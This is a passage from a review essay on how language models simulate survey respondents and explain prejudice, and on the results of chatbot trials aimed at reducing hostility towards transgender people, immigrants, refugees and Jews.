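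Chapala and colleagues think that safety training causes much of the lean, but they tested only safety-trained models. The acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so a political slant could produce the same pattern. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that editing models to stop them refusing requests had mixed results across model families. It treats safety training as a tentative and secondary explanation of errors in simulated answers.

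Asking in the third person ("How would this respondent assess...?") brought GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama somewhat closer to the real respondents on average. But on the gender question, it pushed the smaller Llama further towards "worse".

The unpredictability of attitudes does not fully explain the errors. In *Survey Transfer Learning*, Amini (2025) trained a small neural network on one survey and adapted it to another, using facts about respondents such as age, race, education and party. The network predicted people's answers better than language models did, especially on sensitive measures such as racial resentment.

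Psychologists' questionnaires have a related problem when given to models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 models on standard scales for sexism, racism and morality. The scores looked meaningful in one respect, since models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items.

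The researchers then compared the scores with the models' output in ordinary tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to a new city. These scales predict behaviour in people, but in the models, lower scores tended to go with more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled women's letters with praise for their warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a senior job. One possible reason is that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training and a request for a letter does not. One task per trait is a limited measure of behaviour, but the result shows that a low questionnaire score does not mean a model has no sexist content to draw on. A direct question about what sexists believe may bring out less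 of that content than an ordinary writing task.

### How models portray the person

An explanation of someone's belief can also convey how much to blame them. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour, such as controlling a partner's money or taking credit for a colleague's work. Ten models responded to two versions of each account, one by a man and one by a woman. In the relationship scenarios, the replies placed full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. Women received more empathy and therapeutic language. In public disputes, the gap in full blame was 6 points. The relationship versions also swapped the partner's sex, so part of the larger gap may come from what the models have learned about men's violence towards women.

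Not all models share this pattern. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* describes a test in which models were asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether it is acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7 when the victim was a man and 1.48 when the victim was a woman. Llama 4 Scout answered 1 in both cases, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 in both.

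Both studies concern conduct rather than beliefs, but a model might likewise attribute a woman's belief in homemaking to her upbringing and a man's belief in it to a wish for control. The model would come close to excusing the woman, and the researcher would learn about the model's double standard rather than a difference between women and men who hold the belief.

Models can also portray a group as outsiders see it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that training text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. They compared free-text answers from 3,200 people with answers from four models instructed to speak as members of 16 groups. For several groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations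 more than what members wrote about themselves. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model gave an answer that began with regret at being unable to visually observe the border.

A model asked to speak as a sexist man may produce a critic's idea of one. Few people call themselves sexist, so most text that uses the label probably comes from critics. Wang and colleagues did not test prejudiced people as a group, but the possibility is a serious worry for anyone who uses such prompts.

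The answers also lacked variety. In 100 replies to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. An "uncensored" model also gave less varied answers than people, so safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Making GPT-4's word choice more random made it incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Those were 2023 models, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated respondents still understate the spread of human opinion, including on immigration.

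The evidence is mixed on whether models exaggerate the link between who people are and what they think. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark on two large surveys in which models treated identity as more predictive of attitudes than it is in real respondents. Yet *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) found that changing the persona hardly affected three models' answers to a questionnaire about gender and sex minorities, while the choice of model mattered far more. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 70,000 answers with those of real respondents and found no clear overall benefit from detailed personas. Some of the worst distortions affected underrepresented subgroups, which may include people who openly endorse an unpopular view.

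Role-play may be the wrong method. According to research summarised in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models describe the distribution of opinion in a group better than they simulate its members. A researcher could therefore ask the model what share of prejudiced people would give each reason, instead of telling it to play a prejudiced person.

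### Objections to Moral Foundations Theory

Even if the generated reasons are accurate, sorting them by moral foundation assumes that the foundations are real and distinct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) outlines the main rival, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which holds that moral judgements largely come down to perceived harm between people. On this view, a man who calls motherhood sacred is really worried that someone, probably a child, will suffer if mothers go out to work, so classifying his answer under purity would miss his motive.

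Critics also note that the foundations are correlated, so a person's score on one partly predicts their scores on the others. These relations vary across cultures, yet much moral psychology has studied people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Language models add another bias because so much of their training text is in English.

Defenders reply that foundations can be correlated and still be distinct. Studies of people often find several dimensions, and brain scans show different patterns for different moral concerns, even where the active regions overlap. A recent revision of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality, which is why Guo and colleagues have six foundations instead of the original five. The split may improve the fit with the data, but it does not answer the claim that all six are based on harm.

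Yu and colleagues offer a new kind of evidence for defenders of moral foundations theory. In 14 language models, they identified a pattern of internal activity for each of the five original foundations. The patterns helped to distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled with different foundations, and strengthening a pattern changed the model's moral judgements predictably. Yu and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several dimensions. A harm theorist could disagree, because the models learned from text. The result shows that people write about betrayal and cruelty differently, but perceived harm could still drive both judgements.

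The two theories predict different responses if good evidence convinces the man that children of working mothers do just as well. If he held his view because he thought children were harmed, he should agree less with the homemaker claim. If he thinks of motherhood as a sacred duty regardless of the consequences, he should hardly change his mind.

### Coding what people actually wrote

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by having a model classify human text instead of inventing reasons. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, did this with 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 US presidential election. They took six categories from existing theories of hostility between groups:

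| Category | What the post does |
|---|---|
| Boundary construction | Separates "them" from "us", for example by saying that trans women are men |
| Threat construction | Presents a group as a danger to safety, values, resources or status |
| Scapegoating | Blames a group for a social problem |
| Negative evaluation | Expresses contempt or strong dislike |
| Dehumanisation | Denies or reduces a group's humanity or moral standing |
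| Action orientation | Supports excluding, punishing or otherwise harming a group |

Two trained people independently labelled a sample of posts. Their agreement was 0.643 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the two labellers had settled their disagreements, Gerard and colleagues tested five models on 600 of these judgements. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a kappa of 0.588 with the human labels, close to the agreement between the two people. It found 93% of the cases people had marked, but 30% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. That share could be higher in the full collection, where hostile posts are rarer than in the test. Gerard and colleagues added artificial labelling errors to their data and found that the main relationships between categories still held.

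The two strongest links were between boundaries and threats, and between threats and calls for action. These two alone provided 74% of the improvement in prediction that all 15 possible links provided together. The two links from theories that centre on dehumanisation provided 14%.

Gerard and colleagues followed 2,513 narratives, each a set of posts about the same event or claim. Surprisingly, threats came before calls for action in only 40% of the narratives where one clearly preceded the other, although several theories hold that people first come to see a group as a threat and then want to act against it. Often people called for a group's exclusion before claims that it was dangerous appeared. This resembles rationalisation but is only weak evidence of it, because different people wrote the posts, and someone may have feared a group long before saying so.

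Gerard and colleagues warn that rhetoric does not reveal psychology. A post that presents immigrants as dangerous may express the writer's fear, an attempt to frighten readers, or both. Their data show that an argument circulates and that people choose to make it in public, but not what caused anyone's hostility. The categories also came from the researchers, as the foundations did in Guo and colleagues' prompt, so a reason that fits none of the six would go uncounted. But here the posts existed before anyone chose the categories, so another team can reread them with a different list.

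### A test of fidelity

A direct test would compare a model's reasons with those of people who endorse the statement. For the homemaker claim, researchers could ask a large anonymous sample whether they agree with each of a dozen statements, so participants do not know which one matters. They would then ask 600 people who agree with the claim to explain why in their own words. An interviewer, or a chatbot that asks people for their own reasons, could follow up on vague answers such as "it's natural". Another 300 people, who disagree with the claim, would write the main reason they think someone who agrees would give.

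The model would get a neutral question about why people agree, with no list of moral values and no information about the asker. Researchers would collect 300 answers from separate conversations. Coders would use half of the believers' answers to draw up a list of reasons. They would then record the main reason in each remaining answer, without knowing whether a believer, an opponent or the model had produced it. Invented results might look like this:

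| Main reason | Believers | Opponents' guesses | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children do better | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Religious duty | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Experience in one's own family | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Natural differences between the sexes | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Society depends on traditional roles | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The main measure could be the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Chapala and colleagues used for survey answers. If *p* is the share of believers who give a reason, *q* the share of the model's answers that give it, and *m* the average of the two, the divergence is

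½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where Σ means adding up over all the reasons. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no reason in common. In this example the model is 0.13 away from the believers, and the opponents' guesses are 0.07 away. Two random groups of 300 believers would differ by only about 0.005. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) uses another distance between distributions to compare virtual personas with real American partisans' views of the opposing party.

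Researchers should set the standard for failure before they collect data. A sensible standard is that the model fails unless its answers are reliably closer to believers' own answers than opponents' guesses are. Otherwise a researcher could learn more by asking a few colleagues who reject the claim. The model in the table fails, mainly because its answers give too little weight to family experience and too much to concern for the social order.

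Even if the proportions match, believers may not recognise the arguments, so a new group of believers should read unlabelled reasons from the model and from other believers, and mark the ones they share. The model fails this part if they mark its reasons clearly less often than those of other believers. Researchers should also repeat the question, varying whether the asker is a feminist or a conservative and whether the believer is a man or a woman. The model's answers should not change with the asker beyond chance, but they should differ between male and female believers about as much as the survey answers do.

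The reasons believers give may not be the ones that sustain their belief. To find out which reasons do, researchers would need to randomly assign some believers to read accurate evidence against one reason and the rest to read something unrelated, then have everyone rate both the reason and the homemaker claim. If the evidence lowers people's confidence in the reason but not their agreement with the claim, the reason probably does not sustain their belief, though it may have helped to produce it years ago. If the evidence does not lower their confidence in the reason, the experiment has not tested whether the reason sustains the belief. The model's answers fail as an account of causes if undermining the reasons it gives most often changes agreement with the claim no more than undermining the reasons it gives least often.

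## Using the arguments to design interventions against prejudice

Guo and colleagues expected that defences of sexism written by language models would help educators and moderators plan interventions. Suppose a man comments under a news story that women are happier at home than at work. Someone who wants to change his mind first has to work out what the comment implies about women, or which value lies behind it. They then have to choose a reply, such as a statistic, a story or an appeal to something he cares about, and get him to read it. To find out whether the reply worked, they would have to measure his attitude and the attitudes of many similar people, including some who got no reply or a different one. They would have to repeat the measurement weeks later, because a change of mind can wear off.

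Most research on counterspeech examines only the replies. Trials of chatbots have also measured participants' attitudes, and several followed up with them after a week or more.

### Writing the reply

Language models often answer hateful posts with general disapproval that would suit any other hateful post. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, tried to get more specific replies by giving the model a description of the stereotype behind the post. They used 496 hateful messages about women, migrants, Jews, Muslims and other groups, in English, Spanish and Italian. A separate model reduced each message to an implied statement, a short sentence that attributes some quality to the group, and two people corrected the results. Native speakers also labelled each stereotype's scope (how widely it is supposed to apply) and the kind of trait it attributes.

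The right reply to an argument may depend on its scope, which can be universal (every member of the group), majority (most members) or essentialist (the group's fixed nature). "Most women are happier at home" is a majority claim, so a survey of working and non-working mothers would provide relevant evidence. "Women are made for the home" is essentialist, and someone who believes it could dismiss the survey by saying that the women in it have lost touch with their nature. Evidence that women's roles have changed from one generation to the next might be a better answer.

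The trait labels are less useful here. They cover intellectual inferiority, moral or criminal threat, economic burden, physical defects, cultural threat and cultural backwardness. All six are derogatory, so they are a poor fit for claims that flatter women while implying they belong in certain roles.

Damo and colleagues had small open models write replies with different amounts of this information. Three native speakers per language then judged replies from Ministral, the model that had done best in automatic tests. They rated its replies to 25 of the messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities and voted for the best reply to each message.

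| Information given with the message | English | Spanish | Italian | Votes, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 11 |
| Implied statement | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 10 |
| Labels | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.21 | 71 |
| Implied statement and labels | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 133 |

The implied statement did not help on its own, perhaps because the model could already infer it from the message. The labels helped in all three languages.

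Some of that gain may come from how the raters scored the replies. "Factuality" meant the number of specific facts in a reply, not whether they were true, and "cogency" depended partly on the number of arguments, so both measures favour longer replies. Damo and colleagues print two replies to an insult against women who want abortions, and the one written with the extra information is about twice as long. It also denies that these women are criminals, an accusation the insult never made and that probably came from the label "moral and criminal threat".

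The raters also scored "effectiveness" by estimating whether a reply would reduce hateful attitudes, but nobody measured readers' attitudes.

People who want to answer hate online may prefer to write part of the reply themselves. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, built a browser extension in which users enter their own ideas and get three suggestions they can edit. Ten participants each answered three hateful messages, first unaided and then with the tool. When they rated one another's replies a week later, the assisted replies scored higher on all five qualities measured. Empathy rose most, from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5, and persuasiveness rose from 3.29 to 3.60. But the raters agreed only weakly, and on some qualities hardly more than chance. Participants also always wrote the assisted replies second, after they had already practised on the same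 messages.

Replies took 54% longer with the tool, averaging 3.9 minutes compared with 2.5 without it. Some participants also disliked the suggestions, which often opened by sympathising with the person who wrote the hateful message. One objected to "textbook phrases" about understanding where the other person was coming from, because they did not understand it. Schmidt and Koch had written the prompt to put empathy ahead of the user's own instructions, and requests for sarcasm or a blunt factual answer often had little effect. Another participant welcomed the restraint, because they tended to be rude online and worried that this reflected badly on their group. Nobody posted the replies, so the study did not test how the people who wrote the hateful messages, or other readers, would react.

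### Matching arguments to a person's values

Moral matching means framing a message in terms of the moral values its recipient holds most strongly. For someone who puts loyalty first, an argument for transgender rights might mention transgender soldiers who have served their country. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o use this method in conversations with American adults.

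Crabtree and colleagues modelled their chatbot conversations on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers talk with voters one to one, usually on the doorstep, listen without judging and exchange personal stories. In an earlier field experiment that they cite, such conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Training volunteers and sending them door to door is expensive, whereas a conversation with the chatbot cost about $0.15.

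All participants first answered a questionnaire about the five original moral foundations and reported their views on transgender people. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,877 people to two groups. The 1,430 in the treatment group had about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which had instructions to increase their support for transgender rights by appealing to their strongest values. The 1,447 in the control group went straight to the final questions.

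One participant said they would not hire a transgender person if they were still a manager. The model replied with an appeal to human dignity and the sanctity of life, and a question about how these might apply at work. When the participant mentioned traditional values and natural roles, the model responded that many cultures had given people who fit neither sex a special place as healers or spiritual guides.

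Immediately afterwards, the treatment group was more supportive on every measure. Crabtree and colleagues give most of the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers typically vary. Depending on the statistical adjustments, the treatment group scored 0.09 to 0.13 higher on agreement with statements about equal rights, 0.23 to 0.28 higher on willingness to take actions such as signing a petition, and 0.22 to 0.29 higher on an index that combined the measures. It also scored about four or five points higher on a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards transgender people.

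These figures may be too high, because 12.2% of the treatment group dropped out before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who quit mainly resented being lectured about transgender rights, those who stayed would look more supportive even if the conversation had changed nobody's views. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for participants' earlier views and other characteristics, and the effects remained. They also calculated the effects assuming that the uneven dropout had distorted the results as much as possible. Only the effect on willingness to act would then certainly be above zero.

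The researchers contacted the participants again a week later, and 1,155 people, fewer than half the original sample, responded. With the fullest set of adjustments, the effect on warmth had fallen from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04. Neither was still clearly different from zero. The effect on agreement with equal rights also lost statistical significance, but the estimate barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.087. The smaller sample could no longer distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Willingness to act therefore fairly clearly faded, but it is much less clear that opinions about rights went back to what they had been.

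It is also unclear whether moral matching contributed anything, because no group received arguments that did not match their values. The trial only compared a whole conversation with no conversation. GPT-4o also did not match its arguments very closely. Fairness was its main theme in about nine in ten conversations, whatever the participant valued most. It used both of a participant's top two moral foundations in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%.

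Crabtree and colleagues used this variation to look for signs that matching matters. Right after the conversation, participants whose top two foundations both featured in it were about 4.8 points warmer than otherwise similar participants for whom neither did. A week later there was no clear difference. But the researchers had not randomly assigned the degree of matching. A person who talks readily about fairness gives the model more chances to do the same, and may also be easier to persuade of equal rights. Participants who cared more about purity, loyalty or authority changed their opinions about rights less than others, and these are the people moral matching should help most. Crabtree and colleagues also mention two other experiments in which personalised messages from a model had little advantage over generic ones. A better test would randomly assign participants to receive arguments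 based on either their highest-ranked or their lowest-ranked foundations, and check the transcripts to confirm that the model complied.

### Stories and role-play

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a model about either immigration or, for comparison, smartphones, in conversations with the same structure. Because both groups chatted with a friendly program, that alone can't explain any greater softening in the immigration group's answers.

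Prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the conversation about immigration. The average person in that group would have been at about the 45th percentile for prejudice in the smartphone group. Support for policies that favour immigrants was 0.14 standard deviations higher. Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. That effect is small, but it lasted through weeks of the 2024 US election campaign, in which immigration was a major issue.

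Costello and colleagues then found that the best predictor of a change of mind was a sequence in which the model asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of information alone did not predict change. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who readily admit that they lack experience may be more open to persuasion anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a field experiment with human canvassers, in which conversations that included an exchange of stories reduced hostility to unauthorised immigrants for at least four months, while otherwise identical conversations without the stories had no detectable effect.

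The stories can also be written in advance instead of generated by a language model. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a social media chatbot that detected the topic of each message and chose a suitable reply from a prepared set. The replies drew on scripts that allies of transgender people had used when canvassing in person. Prejudice fell in the adjusted estimates, but dropout again differed between the groups, and the range of estimates that allows for the worst case includes zero.

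*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of conversation within the same trials, using a small open model from OpenAI. In the debunking version, participants said what worried them about refugees and the model responded with facts. In the interview, the model asked participants to explain their views and offered no counterarguments. The empathy version had them think about refugees' fear and loss. In the role-play, they imagined being refugees leaving home or arriving at a border, and described what they thought and felt. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

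The table gives the change in support for refugees, such as willingness to help them, in percentage points compared with the control group. The British column comes from a trial with 554 participants, and the Kenyan column from one with 250. The last column comes from a separate British trial, also with 554 participants, 521 of whom answered again after two weeks.

| Conversation | Britain, immediately | Kenya, immediately | Britain, two weeks later |
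|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking | 1.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Role-play | 9.7 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

All the immediate effects were statistically significant except that of debunking in Britain, but none of the effects was significant after two weeks. The role-play clearly worked best at first. It also had twelve rounds, while the other three conversations had six, but its effect on support remained when the researchers accounted for conversation length.

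Bashardoust and colleagues think debunking did little in Britain because views about refugees depend more on identity and a sense of threat than on facts. The Kenyan result does not fit this explanation very well, because debunking and empathy worked about equally well there. The researchers also gave some participants a leaflet of facts with no conversation. Only the role-play increased support significantly more than the leaflet did, in both countries. A leaflet might do nearly as well as the other methods and would not need a model.

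People became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations changed general perceptions of them, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem. This willingness may be enough for a charity looking for support, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a reduction in prejudice.

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) analysed a trial in which 658 white Americans talked with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model argued that immigrants from Latin America and other Americans share one identity, that these immigrants can be both Latin American and American, or that the groups are separate. A control group talked about technology. After hearing either of the first two arguments, people were less likely to see immigrants as a separate group and said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But the conversations had no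 significant effect on how many people signed up to an email list for organisations that help immigrants.

### Answering the reasons people give

The antisemitic claim that a few Jewish families secretly control world events can be checked against the facts, so a model can answer it with evidence. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested whether this works. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report.

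Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults, about half of those they surveyed, who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. Each participant explained the belief in their own words and gave their evidence for it. A model summarised their answer in a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. One group then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to talk them out of it with facts and without scolding. A control group discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

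The debunking conversation reduced confidence by 13.1 points compared with the control group and 9.3 points compared with the group that got the warning. The warning made the purpose of the study obvious without offering any evidence. Some of the 13 points may therefore come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but most of the effect needs another explanation. The conversation worked somewhat less well on the participants who were most hostile to Jews or believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories in general.

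Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 participants answered again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the original effect on belief remained. In the debunking group, average confidence fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 immediately afterwards and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so four-fifths of the drop remained. The 49% estimate is lower mainly because confidence had also fallen in the control group by then.

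Attitudes to Jews changed much less. Across all participants, the debunking group rated Jews only 0.95 points more favourably than the control group on a 0–100 scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among the 266 participants who had rated Jews below 50 at the start, the conversation raised the rating by 7.3 points. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 53% of this increase remained after a month, though a simple comparison of the groups at that point found no significant difference.

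This trial comes close to testing whether a reason sustains a prejudice, because it weakened the reason and then measured the attitude. Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories help cause hostility to Jews. That is a reasonable reading for the 266, though their opinion of Jews could also have improved for reasons other than their weaker belief in the theories, since they spent ten minutes reading a polite, well-informed case against antisemitism. Most participants believed an antisemitic theory but rated Jews at 50 or above, and losing some of that belief made little difference to their rating.

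The refugee trials and this one seem to disagree about debunking because they measured different things. This trial found a large effect on belief in the specific claim that the model was used to refute. Neither this trial nor the refugee trials found an overall change in general attitudes to the group.

### Disagreement without persuasion

All these trials measure success by whether people move towards the view the researchers favour. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, doubt that such movement is good evidence of the quality of a person's thinking. A person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired of the conversation or deferring to a program that seems to know more.

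Their alternative is CONSIDER, a prototype meant to help people understand their own values by arguing with someone who does not share them. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought people hold their beliefs as dead dogma if they never meet a serious objection. A user picks a divisive topic, such as immigration or abortion, and narrows it to a specific question. The model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It then writes a summary, which the user can confirm or correct.

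A separate model uses the confirmed summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including their core values and the commitments they would not give up. A third model argues from this profile. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues fix the profile in advance because a model that improvised its position might drift towards the user's views or merely contradict them. During the conversation, the third model also tries to identify whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. At the end, the user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed, disagreed or might have agreed, how seriously the user took counterarguments, and how strongly concerns such as harm and fairness featured.

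Having users check the summary helps stop the model from attributing reasons to them that they do not hold. The check can fail because a fluent summary may be more appealing than the user's own half-formed thoughts, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that regular users could gradually adopt the model's way of putting things. No real opponent checks the opponent's profile, so it may reflect only a model's guess about what the other side thinks.

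Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also worry about what they call the entrenchment paradox. When a belief is part of someone's identity, an argument against it can feel like an attack and may leave the person more convinced. A man who is proud of providing for his family might hear criticism of the homemaker claim as criticism of his marriage. The average effects in the chatbot trials do not suggest that this happened to most participants, but an average can hide a minority who became more convinced. Unlike those chatbots, CONSIDER opposes the user's view throughout and does not seek agreement. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. No trial has yet measured whether it leads to reflection or entrenchment.

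### Whether the interventions needed generated defences

None of the chatbot trials started with a set of defences that a model had written. Crabtree and colleagues used a questionnaire and what participants said in the conversation. Costello and colleagues had the model ask about people's experiences, and both debunking trials had participants state their own beliefs or worries. Offer-Westort and colleagues used scripts from human canvassers.

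The counterspeech studies come a little closer, because a program may have drafted some of the hateful messages they used. Both took these messages from versions of the same dataset, which Schmidt and Koch describe as semi-automatically constructed and reviewed by experts. But the messages express prejudice without explaining why it might be morally acceptable, and researchers could have used posts by real people just as well.

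CONSIDER could produce a defence of prejudice, depending on the user. For example, someone who argues for admitting more immigrants might get an opponent who considers immigrants a threat. The generated argument is essential because without it the user would have no opponent. But the model writes it for one user who has just stated the opposite view, to clarify that user's values rather than to find out where prejudice comes from.

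The success of some of these interventions is therefore not evidence that generated defences have the benefit Guo and colleagues claim. A chatbot has to be able to respond to prejudiced arguments, but that does not mean anyone has to make it write them out beforehand. It can probably respond to them because its training text contained many of them.

When a conversation is possible, asking the person also seems the better method. Rabb and colleagues counted the distinct claims participants made in support of each conspiracy theory. For the theory that Jews are deliberately changing the make-up of the US population, 60% of the claims each came from only one participant, compared with 31% to 53% for the other five theories. A prepared list of the most common arguments would have missed many of the points people raised.

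Generated defences might be more useful to someone who cannot ask prejudiced people for their reasons, such as a teacher planning a lesson or a charity writing a leaflet. They could also help researchers find weak replies to these arguments before a trial. Crabtree and colleagues suggest testing chatbots on invented moral profiles, and a model that played a prejudiced participant could serve a similar purpose. In each case, though, interviews or existing posts might supply the same arguments with less doubt about whether anyone believes them.

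An experiment could test whether model-generated defences of a prejudice help teachers counter it. Researchers could give one group of teachers defences written by a model, a second group reasons collected from people who hold the view, and a third group neither. Each teacher would write a short lesson, and the researchers would randomly assign students to the lessons and measure their attitudes immediately afterwards and a month later. If the lessons based on the model's defences worked no better than those written with neither source, the defences would not have helped. If they worked better than the third group's lessons but no better than the second's, the defences would have saved researchers from interviewing people, which is a smaller benefit than revealing where prejudice comes from.

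## How explanations of prejudice affect the people who read and write them

A teacher who uses model-written defences of sexism to plan a lesson has to read them, and the students may read them too. Even if nobody is trying to persuade these readers, the defences could make them more lenient towards people with sexist views, or more willing to voice a prejudice they had kept to themselves. Psychologists and economists have studied both effects, but mostly without language models and often in cases of wrongdoing other than prejudice.

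### How a justification releases prejudice

The psychologists Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman published the justification-suppression model in 2003, a theory of why people who feel a prejudice express it at some times and not at others.

In the theory, a manager's dislike of working with mothers, for example, begins as a raw reaction that he may not fully admit even to himself. He suppresses it because his firm forbids discrimination, his colleagues would disapprove, and he thinks of himself as fair. He says nothing and tries to promote people on merit. Then he reads that children do best with their mother at home. This gives him a justification, which releases the suppressed feeling. He can now pass over a mother for promotion and regard it as concern for her children.

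The manager need not dislike mothers more than he did before. Ordinary persuasion changes what someone thinks or feels, but here the argument only removes an obstacle to acting on a dislike he already had. A colleague who never disliked working with mothers could read the same sentence and have no such dislike to act on.

Crandall and Eshleman use "justification" for anything that lets people express a prejudice without punishment or shame, which can include an excuse such as "I was brought up that way." So even the sympathetic account of the man from the small town could give readers with a similar childhood an excuse for their own prejudice.

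People can also use respectable principles to justify prejudice. White, Crandall and Davis (2022) argue that people with negative racial attitudes may invoke democratic values to make the expression of prejudice acceptable and hard to punish. They looked for this by comparing how people value the same principles when someone expresses a racist opinion and when the opinion is unrelated to race. LLaMA-2 produced this kind of argument when it defended a complaint about women by citing everyone's equal right to an opinion.

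The theory also allows a prejudice to come before the belief that seems to support it. A man may dislike immigrants before he comes to see them as dangerous. This order would fit the early calls for exclusion that Gerard and colleagues found.

A language model would contribute to this process by supplying justifications. People have long found these in newspapers and sermons, but a chatbot can tailor one to the manager's own office. Even without requesting a defence, he could ask why some employers avoid hiring mothers, recognise his own feeling in the answer and adopt the reasons it gives.

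### Social cover

A reason can make people more willing to express a stigmatised opinion even if it has not changed their minds. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, describe how this works with a formula. A person will publicly support a policy if

β(*w* + *t*) > γ(*a* − *m*).

The left side is the benefit of speaking out, which depends on how much good the person expects the policy to do (*w*) and how much they like it for other reasons (*t*), which may include prejudice. The right side is the social penalty, which rises with the audience's estimate of *t* after the person speaks (*a*), relative to the average in society (*m*). The weight β is how much the person cares about expressing their view, and γ is how much they care about what others think of them.

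A report that immigrants commit more crime could raise *w* by persuading the person. It could also lower *a*, because the audience can attribute the person's opinion to the report instead of to dislike of immigrants. Bursztyn and colleagues call this second effect social cover.

In one experiment, conservative Americans watched a clip in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson argued that illegal immigrants commit violent crimes at vastly higher rates than citizens. Participants who joined a campaign to immediately deport all illegal immigrants from Mexico could then post a tweet promoting it. One version of the tweet implied that they had seen the clip before joining, so it might have convinced them. The other implied that they had seen it only afterwards. About 64% of participants agreed to post the first version, compared with 47% for the second. Everyone had seen the same clip and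 joined the same campaign, so differences in how much the clip persuaded them cannot explain the gap.

The cover also affected the audience, though less strongly. Other participants saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a bonus. 80% did so without cover, and about 73% did so with it. Cover also raised the share who believed the author had authorised a donation to a pro-immigrant organisation, from 9% to about 14%.

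Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar pattern among liberals who opposed the movement to defund the police, an opinion that other liberals may take as a sign of racism. These liberals were 11 percentage points more likely to post a tweet if it implied that they had first read a criminologist's article on policing and crime. For less stigmatised causes, the implied timing made no difference. In two other experiments, reported in *Disguising Prejudice*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues found that people were substantially more likely to donate publicly to an anti-immigrant organisation if others would know that they had learned of a study linking immigrants to crime.

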